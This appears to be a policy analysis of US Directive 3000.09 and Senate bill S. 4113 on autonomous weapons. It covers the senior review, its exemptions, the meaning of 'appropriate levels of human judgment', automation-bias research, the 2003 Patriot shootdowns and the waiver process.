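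Testing continues after the weapon's initial operational trials. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees weapons testing for the whole department, can order further tests when the software changes, to check that an update hasn't damaged a safety feature. If an update lets the drone land and wait with its engine off, testers would have to find out how it behaves in that new operating state. If the update also changes how the drone moves between states, for example by letting it go straight from waiting to attacking, the Director might require a test of the whole system. The Army also has to keep watching for changes in the drone's surroundings that call for more testing. For example, a classifier trained on summer images may do badly in snow even if the software hasn't changed.

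### The senior review

The Army can field the drone only if it tests well and three senior officials approve it at each of two stages. The drone needs these approvals because it is an autonomous weapon and no exemption covers it.

The first approval must come before formal development. For the largest programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the department commits to engineering a product it intends to buy. For the rest, it begins after an early design review. The Army could therefore do a good deal of research on the drone, and probably build experimental versions, before seeking senior approval. The second approval must come before fielding, which under the directive includes putting a prototype into operational use.

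Three officials must approve the system at each stage. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, decide at both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. If any of them does not approve, the directive's flow chart ends in the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

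The officials must verify seven items at each stage. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it, given how the military plans to use the weapon | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its training and its doctrine allow appropriate judgment and lawful use |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps to the intended limits, or else stops or gets operator input | No separate item |
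| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
| Safety and security | The design minimizes failures and guards against tampering and cyberattack | These protections are in place, and so is monitoring for new causes of failure |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
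| Training | No separate item | Operators and commanders have, and use, adequate training and doctrine |
| Controls | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand them |
| AI policy | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles and strategy | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Officials mostly check plans at the first stage and results at the second. The second stage has no separate item for time limits or risks to non-targets, which is a little odd because that is when officials would first have evidence about both. They would presumably look for it in the test results.

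The 2023 directive created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support them. Its members come from the offices of the under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief AI officer, the test director and the Joint Staff. It can tell the Army whether the drone needs a review and what problems might come up, but it doesn't decide anything. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the group's job was essentially "to put the paper package together" for the senior officials.

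Approval covers a particular weapon for particular uses. Suppose the drone does well against tanks and the Army wants it to hunt supply trucks too. If that changes the intended targets substantially enough to fall outside the original approval, the drone has to go through both stages again. The same is true of substantial changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments or the countermeasures the Army expects from the enemy. Scharre calls this rule "particularly consequential". Trucks look much more like civilian vehicles than tanks do, so a new review makes sense. But the directive doesn't define "substantially", and a developer who retrains the drone's classifier every few weeks could reasonably be unsure which version needs a new review.

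Once the drone is in service, the Army must certify that its operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the drone must follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement, which are the military's orders about when its forces may fire. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

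### Four exemptions from the review

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review. It doesn't explain why, but the conditions on each exemption and Scharre's writing about them suggest the reasons.

**Semi-autonomous weapons** are exempt. An operator selects the target, so a person still makes the decision that worries people most about autonomous weapons. The Army could use this exemption by redesigning its drone to wait for approval before each attack, but the drone could not also keep an autonomous mode. Scharre notes that the 2023 directive made this rule explicit, which matters for existing weapons such as Patriot whose modes differ in autonomy.

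**Supervised defense of people.** An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is exempt if it defends a base, ship or vehicle with people in it against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a person to handle. Like the warship's missile-defense gun, it has to respond quickly, and the lives of the people on board may depend on it. The exemption covers only local defense, and the weapon may target only materiel, not people. It could still kill people, because Scharre includes aircraft and vehicles among materiel targets, and they often have people inside.

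Under the 2012 directive, the exempt weapon had to be in the same place as the people it was defending. Scharre explains that this let them shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version also exempts "networked" defense, in which the weapon can be somewhere else. A supervisor still has to be able to stop it, but may have to do so over a connection that an enemy can attack.

**Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles.** This exemption was new in 2023. Previously the Navy would have needed senior approval to put a supervised defensive system such as Aegis on a ship without a crew. The military presumably expected to have many more drones and robot ships and didn't want three top officials to have to approve every weapon that protects them. Scharre noticed that the new exemption lacks the words about local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks, so the conditions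 are looser for defending an uncrewed ship than a crewed one. A supervised weapon on an uncrewed ship could arguably destroy a distant missile launcher that hadn't fired yet and still be exempt.

The directive exempts autonomous weapons that use **non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment**. The 2012 text gives "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. A jammer that picks out enemy radios by itself is exempt even if nobody supervises it. Jamming the wrong radio usually does less harm than blowing up the wrong vehicle, and the operator can undo it by turning the jammer off.

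None of the four covers the Army's tank-hunting drone. It selects its own targets, it attacks instead of defending, and it uses explosives.

A program that claims an exemption has to document the claim before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre describes this as a box to check in the buying process, so that no weapon misses the review through oversight. The exemptions also depend on how the military intends to use the weapon. A commander would need specific approval from the senior officials to set an exempt defensive gun to attack passing trucks on its own.

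### From 2012 to 2023

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the original directive on November 21, 2012. It was due to expire after ten years unless the Department of Defense renewed it. The department amended it in May 2017, though Human Rights Watch says the amendment changed nothing substantive. The press release for the 2023 version, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, cited the department's deadlines for reissuing directives among the reasons for the update, along with changes in the department and in the world.

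Horowitz called the result "not a major policy change", and the texts largely support that description. The human-judgment standard and the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon are unchanged. The 2012 directive already required three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

Several of the changes made the rules stricter. The 2012 version required a weapon to operate within the intended time but not within an intended area. Officials had to verify five items before development and six before fielding, but these did not include the risk to non-targets or the AI principles, which did not exist yet.

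Scharre considers the 2023 directive's definition of "specific target group" its most significant clarification. Both versions let a semi-autonomous weapon attack such a group if an operator has selected it, but the 2012 directive never defined the term. The Army could have argued that all the tanks in the valley were one group, which would have made its drone semi-autonomous and therefore exempt. The 2023 glossary rules this out by specifying that a type of target is not a specific group.

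Besides widening the exemptions, the new directive loosened other rules. The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the new one requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs now holds the military's seat in the review, instead of the Chairman. Retesting each new operating state was mandatory and is now at the test director's discretion.

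The 2012 directive also required the designers of a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to make sure that it would not start selecting its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 version leaves this rule out. The omission may not matter much, because a drone designed to select its own targets when jammed would now have an autonomous mode, and the Army would have to send it for review. But the old rule explicitly kept such a drone out of the exempt category, while the new version depends on somebody recognizing the drone's behavior when jammed as an autonomous mode.

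Gallego (2026), a senator writing to Hegseth, feared that the rewrite Trump ordered in June could compress testing.

### What the public knows about its use

Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the senior review as "incredibly rigorous", though no weapon was then known to have gone through it. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that the directive had not yet required a review of any weapon, according to Human Rights Watch. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that Horowitz confirmed at a 2022 event that no part of the department had triggered the full process.

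The review went unused for about its first decade. It may have deterred people from proposing autonomous weapons, or led them to keep an operator in charge of choosing targets. Or the exemptions may already have covered most of what the military wanted to build. Scharre adds that the old directive didn't make clear how to start a review or whom to ask whether a weapon needed one.

Since the revision, the department has stopped answering the question. At a briefing for civil society groups on January 30, 2023, an official said the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons might need review but would not discuss individual ones. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (Vincent, 2023) reports that an official said in October that the department could not comment on the review of any particular system and had nothing to add about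 systems that had completed review or were undergoing it. The official gave no explicit reason.

Congress responded by requiring a yearly report through 2029. In it, the Secretary of Defense must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those that received a waiver, those under review and those that failed to win approval. The requirement, which DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) describes, became law in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. A later law, summarized in the AI legislation database AGORA, also requires notice to Congress within 30 days of any waiver.

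The annual reports must be unclassified, although they can have a classified annex. But they go to congressional committees, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish them. The first was due on December 31, 2025, and no public copy seems to have appeared. So nobody outside the government can say how many weapons, if any, the officials have approved, refused or waived through since 2022.

Other public evidence doesn't show whether the review now includes any real counterparts to the Army's imaginary drone. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. In April, its *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) added that no frontier AI model was publicly known to be inside such a weapon. Just Security mentions projects that might eventually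 qualify, such as Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, partly shows how the department follows its own AI policies. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials working on 10 military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI guidelines. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. As of February, the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its 10 positions.

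The survey was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and NPR doesn't indicate whether any of them needed senior review. Still, the three officials have to verify that a weapon complies with the department's AI principles and, before it is fielded, that a monitoring regime exists. They will have trouble verifying the monitoring if the people building the weapon don't know whether any is planned.

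### Human Rights Watch's objections

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticized the new directive in a 2023 review. The Pentagon official at the January briefing, whom the group does not name, had answers to some of its complaints.

A few of these concern single words. The 2012 directive used "shall" for many duties, and the new one uses "will". The group takes "shall" as the mark of a legal obligation. The official said the change was unintentional and followed the department's style guide. That explanation seems sufficient, since the guide does tell writers not to use "shall".

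The switch from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" is more serious. Human Rights Watch objects to it, and Scharre, who is otherwise fairly positive about the revision, agrees that the new requirement is softer. No amount of testing can ensure that a drone will never attack a tractor, so the new wording may be more realistic. But it makes it easier to approve a weapon when tests leave some doubt.

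The group also complained that the department had deleted several references to "control". The old text required weapons to be robust against failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", such as hackers. The official said the deletion was for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the mental act of judging. The deletion probably makes little practical difference, because the 2023 text still requires controls for deactivating a weapon's functions and protection against unauthorized parties who interfere with its operation.

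The definition of an "unintended engagement", the kind of accident that the directive exists to prevent, also changed. It used to mean force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, and it now means force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the new definition leaves out indirect harm, such as when an attack damages civilian infrastructure and so hurts the people who depend on it. The official said the department had meant to broaden the definition. Neither account fits the text perfectly. "Against" does sound narrower, but both versions also include unacceptable collateral damage, which would cover at least some of the harm the group has in mind.

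More broadly, the group worries that a clear procedure will produce more autonomous weapons. Outside experts similarly told Breaking Defense (2023) that the flow chart and the working group had turned an amorphous process into one a developer could complete, without adding major new limits. Horowitz called the working group "good governance", and Scharre valued the clearer rules because they make a missed review less likely. These views are compatible, because an Army office that knows which form to file and where to send it is less likely to evade the review and also more likely to propose an autonomous weapon in the first place.

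Human Rights Watch welcomes the directive's new limits on area and says that several of its requirements could help keep people involved if the department applies them properly. But it wants the process to be public, and it wants an outright ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control and on those that target people. It also objects that the directive lets the United States sell autonomous weapons abroad under its ordinary export procedures, after which it would lose exclusive control over them.

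The second exemption doesn't cover weapons that select people as targets, so a drone that hunted foot soldiers would need the senior review. The Army could field it if the three officials approved it at both stages.

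## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, while S. 4113 would forbid the Pentagon to employ lethal force without that judgment. The Pentagon could therefore violate the ban with a drone that meets the directive's design rule, if a commander launched it without thinking about what it might hit. Neither text defines an appropriate level, so the best guide to the phrase is how the United States has explained it to other governments.

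### How the United States explains the phrase

The phrase dates from the 2012 directive, and Scharre calls it a centerpiece of the US position at the United Nations. Since 2014 the United States has taken part in talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Many governments and campaigners there want a rule about human "control", but the United States prefers the word "judgment". According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment.

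The fullest official explanation is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the talks in Geneva that August. In it the government called "appropriate" a "flexible term". The right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of one weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, for example, can hit an incoming missile much faster and more accurately than a gunner could by hand.

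The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve each strike it recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment". Automating basic tasks can give the operator more time to understand the situation. Taking control away from a person can even serve that person's intentions. The paper's example is an Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

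On this view, people can exercise their judgment before the weapon finds a target. The United States wrote that the directive reflects a "deliberate decision" to permit weapons programmed to make targeting decisions. The commander still has to make the legal judgments, such as whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians. The weapon doesn't need to make those judgments if people have limited where and what it can attack. For example, a commander could confine it to an enemy headquarters complex, where everything is a military objective, much as artillery can target an area of land. Or engineers could build it to react only to a signal that civilian objects don't generally emit, such as that of an enemy radar.

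The Congressional Research Service also reads the standard as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control. Pentagon officials sometimes describe it less carefully. In June 2026, one told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with a directive that permits autonomous weapons, unless the "loop" includes the decision to launch.

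### One munition under three rules

Suppose a commander wants to send a loitering munition to spend two hours searching a square ten kilometers on each side. The munition carries a camera and a classifier trained to recognize one type of enemy tank. The square contains farms and a road.

The simplest rule would require a person to approve every target. The commander decides before launch that the search is worthwhile, and an operator decides later whether to kill. When the munition finds something, it sends the operator a current picture. Seconds or minutes before impact, the operator decides whether the object is a tank, whether its crew is trying to surrender and whether civilians are nearby. If the munition can't reach the operator, it can't attack a new target.

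Most campaigners want a rule requiring "meaningful human control", which is harder to apply because people define it differently. Stop Killer Robots (2018), an international campaign, wanted human control over the "critical functions" of identifying, selecting and applying force to targets. The munition probably couldn't satisfy that unless a person at least confirmed each tank. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which argues for replacing the idea, defines meaningful human control more loosely, as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. Under that definition, the munition could pick its own tanks as long as somebody was watching and could call it off.

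*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), distinguishes control over the weapon's parameters, over the environment where it operates, and through interaction with it during use. A commander could exercise the first two before launch by restricting the munition to tanks and choosing a square without farms. Governments disagree about how much of this control would make up for having nobody to intervene. Human Rights Watch wants a rule requiring meaningful human control over all autonomous weapons not covered by the ban it seeks.

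As the United States explains the human-judgment standard, people can make every decision before launch. The commander has to consider whether enemy tanks are likely to be in the area, what else there might look like a tank, whether the munition has performed well in similar terrain, and whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. The commander also has to decide that two hours and 100 square kilometers are reasonable limits. After launch, nobody has to act unless the munition can't stay within those limits.

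| Rule | Decisions before launch | Decisions during the two hours | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every target | Whether to search the square | An operator approves each tank | The munition can't attack a new target |
| Meaningful human control, defined as oversight and intervention | Target type, area, time and acceptable risk | An operator watches and can call off an attack | The munition has to break off |
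| Human-judgment standard, on the US reading | Target type, area, time and acceptable risk | None, if the munition keeps to its limits | The munition may be able to continue |

A decision made entirely before launch can become outdated. A vehicle driving at 40 kilometers an hour crosses the square in 15 minutes, so the traffic can change completely in two hours. According to the working paper, even an attack on an authorized target can be "unintended" if the facts change significantly after the authorization, for example because the two sides agree to a cease-fire. The directive's time limit helps only if the commander picks a time short enough for the facts to stay roughly the same.

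The munition is also a harder case than the paper's examples. The square contains farms, unlike an enemy headquarters, so the boundary alone doesn't make every target lawful. And a shape in a camera image is probably easier to confuse with something civilian than a military radar signal is. The commander therefore has to rely mostly on the classifier to distinguish soldiers from farmers. To judge whether that is acceptable, the commander needs to know how often the classifier makes mistakes and in what conditions.

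### If the radio link is lost

The bill adds "and supervision" to the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill doesn't define supervision, and the directive permits some autonomous weapons that nobody supervises.

Suppose enemy jamming cuts the munition's link after 40 minutes. If "supervision" means what it does in the directive's term "operator-supervised", the munition couldn't lawfully attack anything from then on, because nobody could stop it. Its designers would have to make it break off any attack when the link fails. This reading gives the two extra words a purpose, which courts generally try to do when they interpret a statute.

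But the same reading would forbid using these weapons where communications are poor or impossible. The Congressional Research Service notes that people expect the weapons to enable such operations, which may be the most useful thing about them. The reading would also mean that Congress was indirectly banning a whole category of weapon that the directive allows, in a provision whose next sentence tells the Pentagon to follow the directive.

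The Pentagon could argue instead that "appropriate levels of" applies to supervision as well as judgment, and that the appropriate level falls when the enemy is jamming. Supervision might then mean limits and instructions that people set in advance. Anja Dahlmann described a similar arrangement as "boxed autonomy" at a UN side event in 2018, according to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS*. People gather the information and set all the safeguards beforehand, and the machine follows predefined failure modes if it detects a problem. On this reading, the directive would let a munition like this keep searching for targets after it lost its link, as long as it stayed inside the square and had time left.

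On the US reading, human judgment already includes setting limits in advance. If setting those limits also counts as supervision, the added words have no effect. In ordinary English, a person who supervises something can see what it is doing. This stricter reading seems better as English, but the Pentagon would presumably choose the looser one because it fits the directive better. Congress could settle the question with one sentence on what a weapon must do when it loses contact.

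### Is the standard too vague to ban anything?

Roberto González, an anthropologist who has written a book on automated warfare, called the undefined word "appropriate" a "loophole that's likely to render the proposed legislation meaningless" in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. Human Rights Watch makes the same complaint about the directive and adds that it isn't clear who determines the appropriate level. In practice it would usually be the Pentagon, which also wants to use the weapon.

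A decent reply is that a fixed rule that suits one weapon can be absurd for another. If the law required an operator to study every target for 30 seconds, the loitering munition could comply easily, but a ship's missile defenses would be useless. If the law required only that an operator be able to switch the weapon off, the ship could comply, but so could a munition that searched a province for a month with one bored person watching. The United States also argued in 2018 that technology changes so quickly that detailed standards may become obsolete soon after governments agree on them.

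This shows that Congress shouldn't impose one level of judgment on every weapon, but Congress could still define the standard. The directive has different rules for different kinds of weapon, such as its exemptions for defensive systems. A statute could do the same, or it could specify what a commander must know before launching a weapon without specifying how long to think about it. For the munition, the commander might need to know its error rate in similar terrain and have recent information about civilians in the square.

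González also overstates the problem somewhat, because some conduct would fail any sensible version of the standard. A commander who launched the munition without knowing what it was programmed to attack could hardly claim to have used appropriate judgment. Neither could an operator who approved every target by reflex, if the Pentagon followed its 2018 explanation. But that explanation isn't in the bill, and most disputes would concern commanders who had given the decision some thought.

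In *A human touch* (2016), the legal scholar Dan Saxon predicted that the increasing speed of autonomous technology, and the pressure to gain a military advantage from it, would eventually make the standard "ineffective and irrelevant". The standard's flexibility makes this easier, because as enemy weapons get faster, the Pentagon can keep concluding that less judgment is appropriate without changing the rule.

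### The military case against approving every target

A rule requiring a person to approve each target would be much clearer. The military argues that such approval would often be too slow, would fail under jamming, and would waste the advantage of large numbers of drones.

Speed matters most in missile defense. Even John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has criticized how the Army used Patriot's automatic mode, accepts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and leaves too little time for a person to take part directly. If a person had to approve each interception, the missile could land before approval came.

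Jamming creates a different problem, because it can prevent an operator from seeing a target and therefore from approving a strike. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly work where radio control is impossible, but an American munition that needed human permission to strike could be useless there.

Swarms would strain their operators. Suppose one operator is responsible for 40 loitering munitions, and each finds a possible target every five minutes. That is 480 possible targets an hour, or one every seven and a half seconds. The Pentagon could assign more operators, but then it would lose some of the savings that make swarms attractive. *Meaningful Human Command* makes a more general version of this point, arguing that it is paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit them to meet requirements for human control.

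These arguments are strong for some weapons and weak for others. The example of missile defense supports an exception for such systems, which the directive already has. It doesn't show that a munition with two hours to search must attack a tank without an operator's approval. A one-minute delay might let the tank escape under trees, but it wouldn't necessarily cost lives on the side that launched the munition.

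Jamming also has a partial solution, because the operator needs a link to choose the target but not necessarily to hit it. Just Security notes that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their connection. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight and complete the attack after losing the signal. But if the enemy jammed the whole square from the start, the commander would have to give up the attack, use another weapon or let the munition choose.

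An operator could approve a swarm's attack on a particular formation of tanks in one decision, at least until the formation scatters. Without such group approvals, the Pentagon would have to accept smaller swarms, more operators or very hurried approvals.

For the loitering munition, then, approval of each target is often feasible, and jamming is the main reason to want an exception.

### Does a person's approval amount to judgment?

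Requiring approval makes sense only if the approver is likely to notice a mistake. The best-known American evidence from combat is more than 20 years old and concerns Patriot, which is much simpler than modern AI. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, the automatic mode came from an earlier system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to shoot at. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft. The Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s with guidance not to use automatic mode. After Patriot engaged Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army became complacent and started to rely on that mode.

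On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. A British inquiry found that the Patriot system had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and that the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly had probably lost power (FlightGlobal, 2004). The inquiry also blamed the classification criteria, the rules for firing and the Patriot crew's training.

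Commanders then added a human check by keeping Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that somebody could check again before anything fired. Soon afterward, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he either didn't know or forgot that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing its pilot.

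The second case suggests that human authorization doesn't guarantee human judgment. Commanders had set up the procedure so that a person would decide whether to fire, but the officer who gave the order that released the missile didn't understand that he was making that decision. Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and hadn't prepared its crews to oversee it. He counts the two shootdowns among 11 ballistic missile engagements in that war, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, decided that Patriot had been given too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The F-18 shootdown suggests that a greater role wouldn't be enough without better training and clearer controls.

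Combat accidents are rare and messy, so researchers have also run experiments. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right and whether its source had been extensively tested or was still in testing.

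People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to follow its advice. They changed their answers 25% of the time after receiving it, compared with about 20% for people with the least AI background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners.

The survey is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. The percentages count every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the untimed practice rounds, barely better than chance, so taking advice may have been sensible. The survey is now a historical baseline, since AI and public experience with it have changed a great deal since 2022.

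*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 future Army officers at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. It compared these cadets with 702 participants from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians did so in 9.0%.

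Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, according to the researchers' statistical model. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, while the civilians switched almost equally often for both.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. They take this as a sign that people distrust algorithms even more than they over-trust them. That is probably a misreading, because the number of rounds in the analysis is close to the number of *all* easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the participant's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept the answer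 after the AI gave the same one would then count as rejecting correct advice.

The result on wrong advice is mildly encouraging for defenders of human approval, since the cadets resisted most of it. But it doesn't establish that military training explains why they did better than the civilians. The cadets also scored much higher in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%) and took the test three years after the civilians did. The model adjusts for practice scores and AI background, but neither predicted who would follow bad advice, so the cause of the cadets' advantage remains unclear.

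The experiment also differs from approving a munition's targets in ways that probably lead it to overstate human performance. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. An operator watching the munition's feed would usually see the AI's answer first, as a box around something labeled "tank". The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raises no alarm. A supervisor who can call off an attack has to avoid that error, possibly after hours in which nothing has gone wrong. After the Patriot shootdowns, an Army general described the difficulty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

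Software could help by offering the operator only safe choices. However, *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a delivery drone, notes that restricting an overseer's options can prevent harm but may also undermine the moral responsibility that was the reason for having an overseer. If the munition's software grayed out every option except "attack", the operator's approval would mean very little.

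The philosopher Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, gives a reason to doubt that the human-judgment standard avoids these problems by letting the commander decide calmly before launch. The paper concerns AI agents that combine battlefield data and are based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A commander could tell such an agent in plain language to work out which of several trucks contains a hostage. The agent would determine which sensors to use, which reports to rely on and how to reconcile them. By the time the commander saw an answer, the agent would have done most of the interpretation. Davidovic argues that this makes human judgment ineffectual in that part of the process, and that some of these agents are incompatible with the "context-appropriate human judgment and control" that governments have discussed at the UN.

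This argument is philosophical rather than experimental, and commanders have always relied on staff to filter information. But a commander can question staff officers and learn over months whose reports to trust. Commanders might become able to do the same with an agent if the Pentagon tests it well and it can show which evidence it used. Davidovic found no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice, a leading system for combining battlefield data, has a language-model agent at its core. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". If an agent's report listed enemy tanks and no civilians in the ten-kilometer square, the commander's judgment before launch could be only as good as that report.

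## How the Secretary of Defense could waive the ban

Subsection (c) of S. 4113, the US Senate text, lets the Pentagon use a weapon that doesn't meet the human-judgment standard if the Secretary of Defense waives "the prohibitions under subsection (b)(3)" for it. The Secretary has to certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and that the weapon errs no more often than trained people do.

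The one-page summary from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office doesn't mention the waiver, and its argument for the bill is hard to reconcile with one. According to the summary, militaries must determine which decisions stay under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". Yet those merits are half of the test for granting a waiver.

### The Secretary's decision

The Secretary has to decide personally. The words "without delegation" mean that an under secretary such as Emil Michael could recommend a waiver but not sign one.

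Each waiver covers one "system", which presumably means a type of weapon rather than an individual weapon. If the Secretary waived the ban for the loitering munition that searches farmland for tanks, the Army could launch ten thousand of those munitions under that waiver.

A waiver lasts for up to a year, and the Secretary can renew it for up to another year. The bill doesn't cap the number of renewals, so a Secretary who wanted a third year would probably get it, though a strict reader might argue that the bill allows only one renewal. Each renewal seems to need a new certification, because the same "if" clause governs both waiving and renewing.

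The bill doesn't define "extraordinary circumstances affecting the national security of the United States". The circumstances must "require" the waiver, so it shouldn't be enough that the weapon would be useful. A war in which enemy jamming had made remote control impossible would clearly qualify, but it's less clear whether a peacetime arms race would. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior defense officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, and a Secretary could give the same reason for a waiver.

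A Secretary would also have a strong reason never to use this power. Asking for a waiver comes close to admitting that the weapon will kill without appropriate human judgment and supervision. Because "appropriate" is flexible, the Pentagon could usually argue that the commander's decisions before launch were enough. The ban then wouldn't apply, and the Secretary wouldn't have to certify anything or tell anyone. The waiver is more useful if "supervision" means that someone must be able to stop the weapon, because a munition that had lost its radio link could then lawfully attack only under a waiver.

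### What Congress would learn, and when

The certification goes to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. The Secretary must also notify Congress within five days after issuing the waiver. The waiver doesn't need Congress's approval, and the bill gives Congress no special way to cancel it.

The Act is slightly unclear about when the certification is due. The Secretary may waive the ban "if" the Secretary certifies the two findings to the committees, which suggests that the certification must come first. But the notice has to include the certification, which suggests that it can arrive up to five days after the waiver, a long time in an air campaign as fast as the one against Iran.

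The Secretary's notice would have to explain the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It would also have to cover test results, training and tactics, when and where the weapon is intended to be used, measures against unintended engagements, procedures for switching functions on and off, and monitoring after deployment.

Existing law requires much less than the bill. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance*, the Secretary has 30 days to tell the defense committees about a waiver under Directive 3000.09 or any successor. The notice must include only the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Both this notice and the one the bill requires must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Neither the existing law nor the bill requires anyone to publish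 the notices, and a Secretary would probably put the most interesting details, such as the error rate, in the annex.

The most serious drafting problem in the notice provisions is that the ban's first sentence concerns employment, while the five-day deadline runs from a waiver "for formal development" or "for fielding". Suppose the Army fielded the loitering munition years ago, with an operator approving each target, and the Secretary now waives the ban so that the munition can attack without approval. That waiver isn't for development, and it arguably isn't for fielding either, because the munition is already in service. The Secretary would still owe the committees a certification, but perhaps not the detailed notice, even though this is the sort of waiver Congress would most want to know about.

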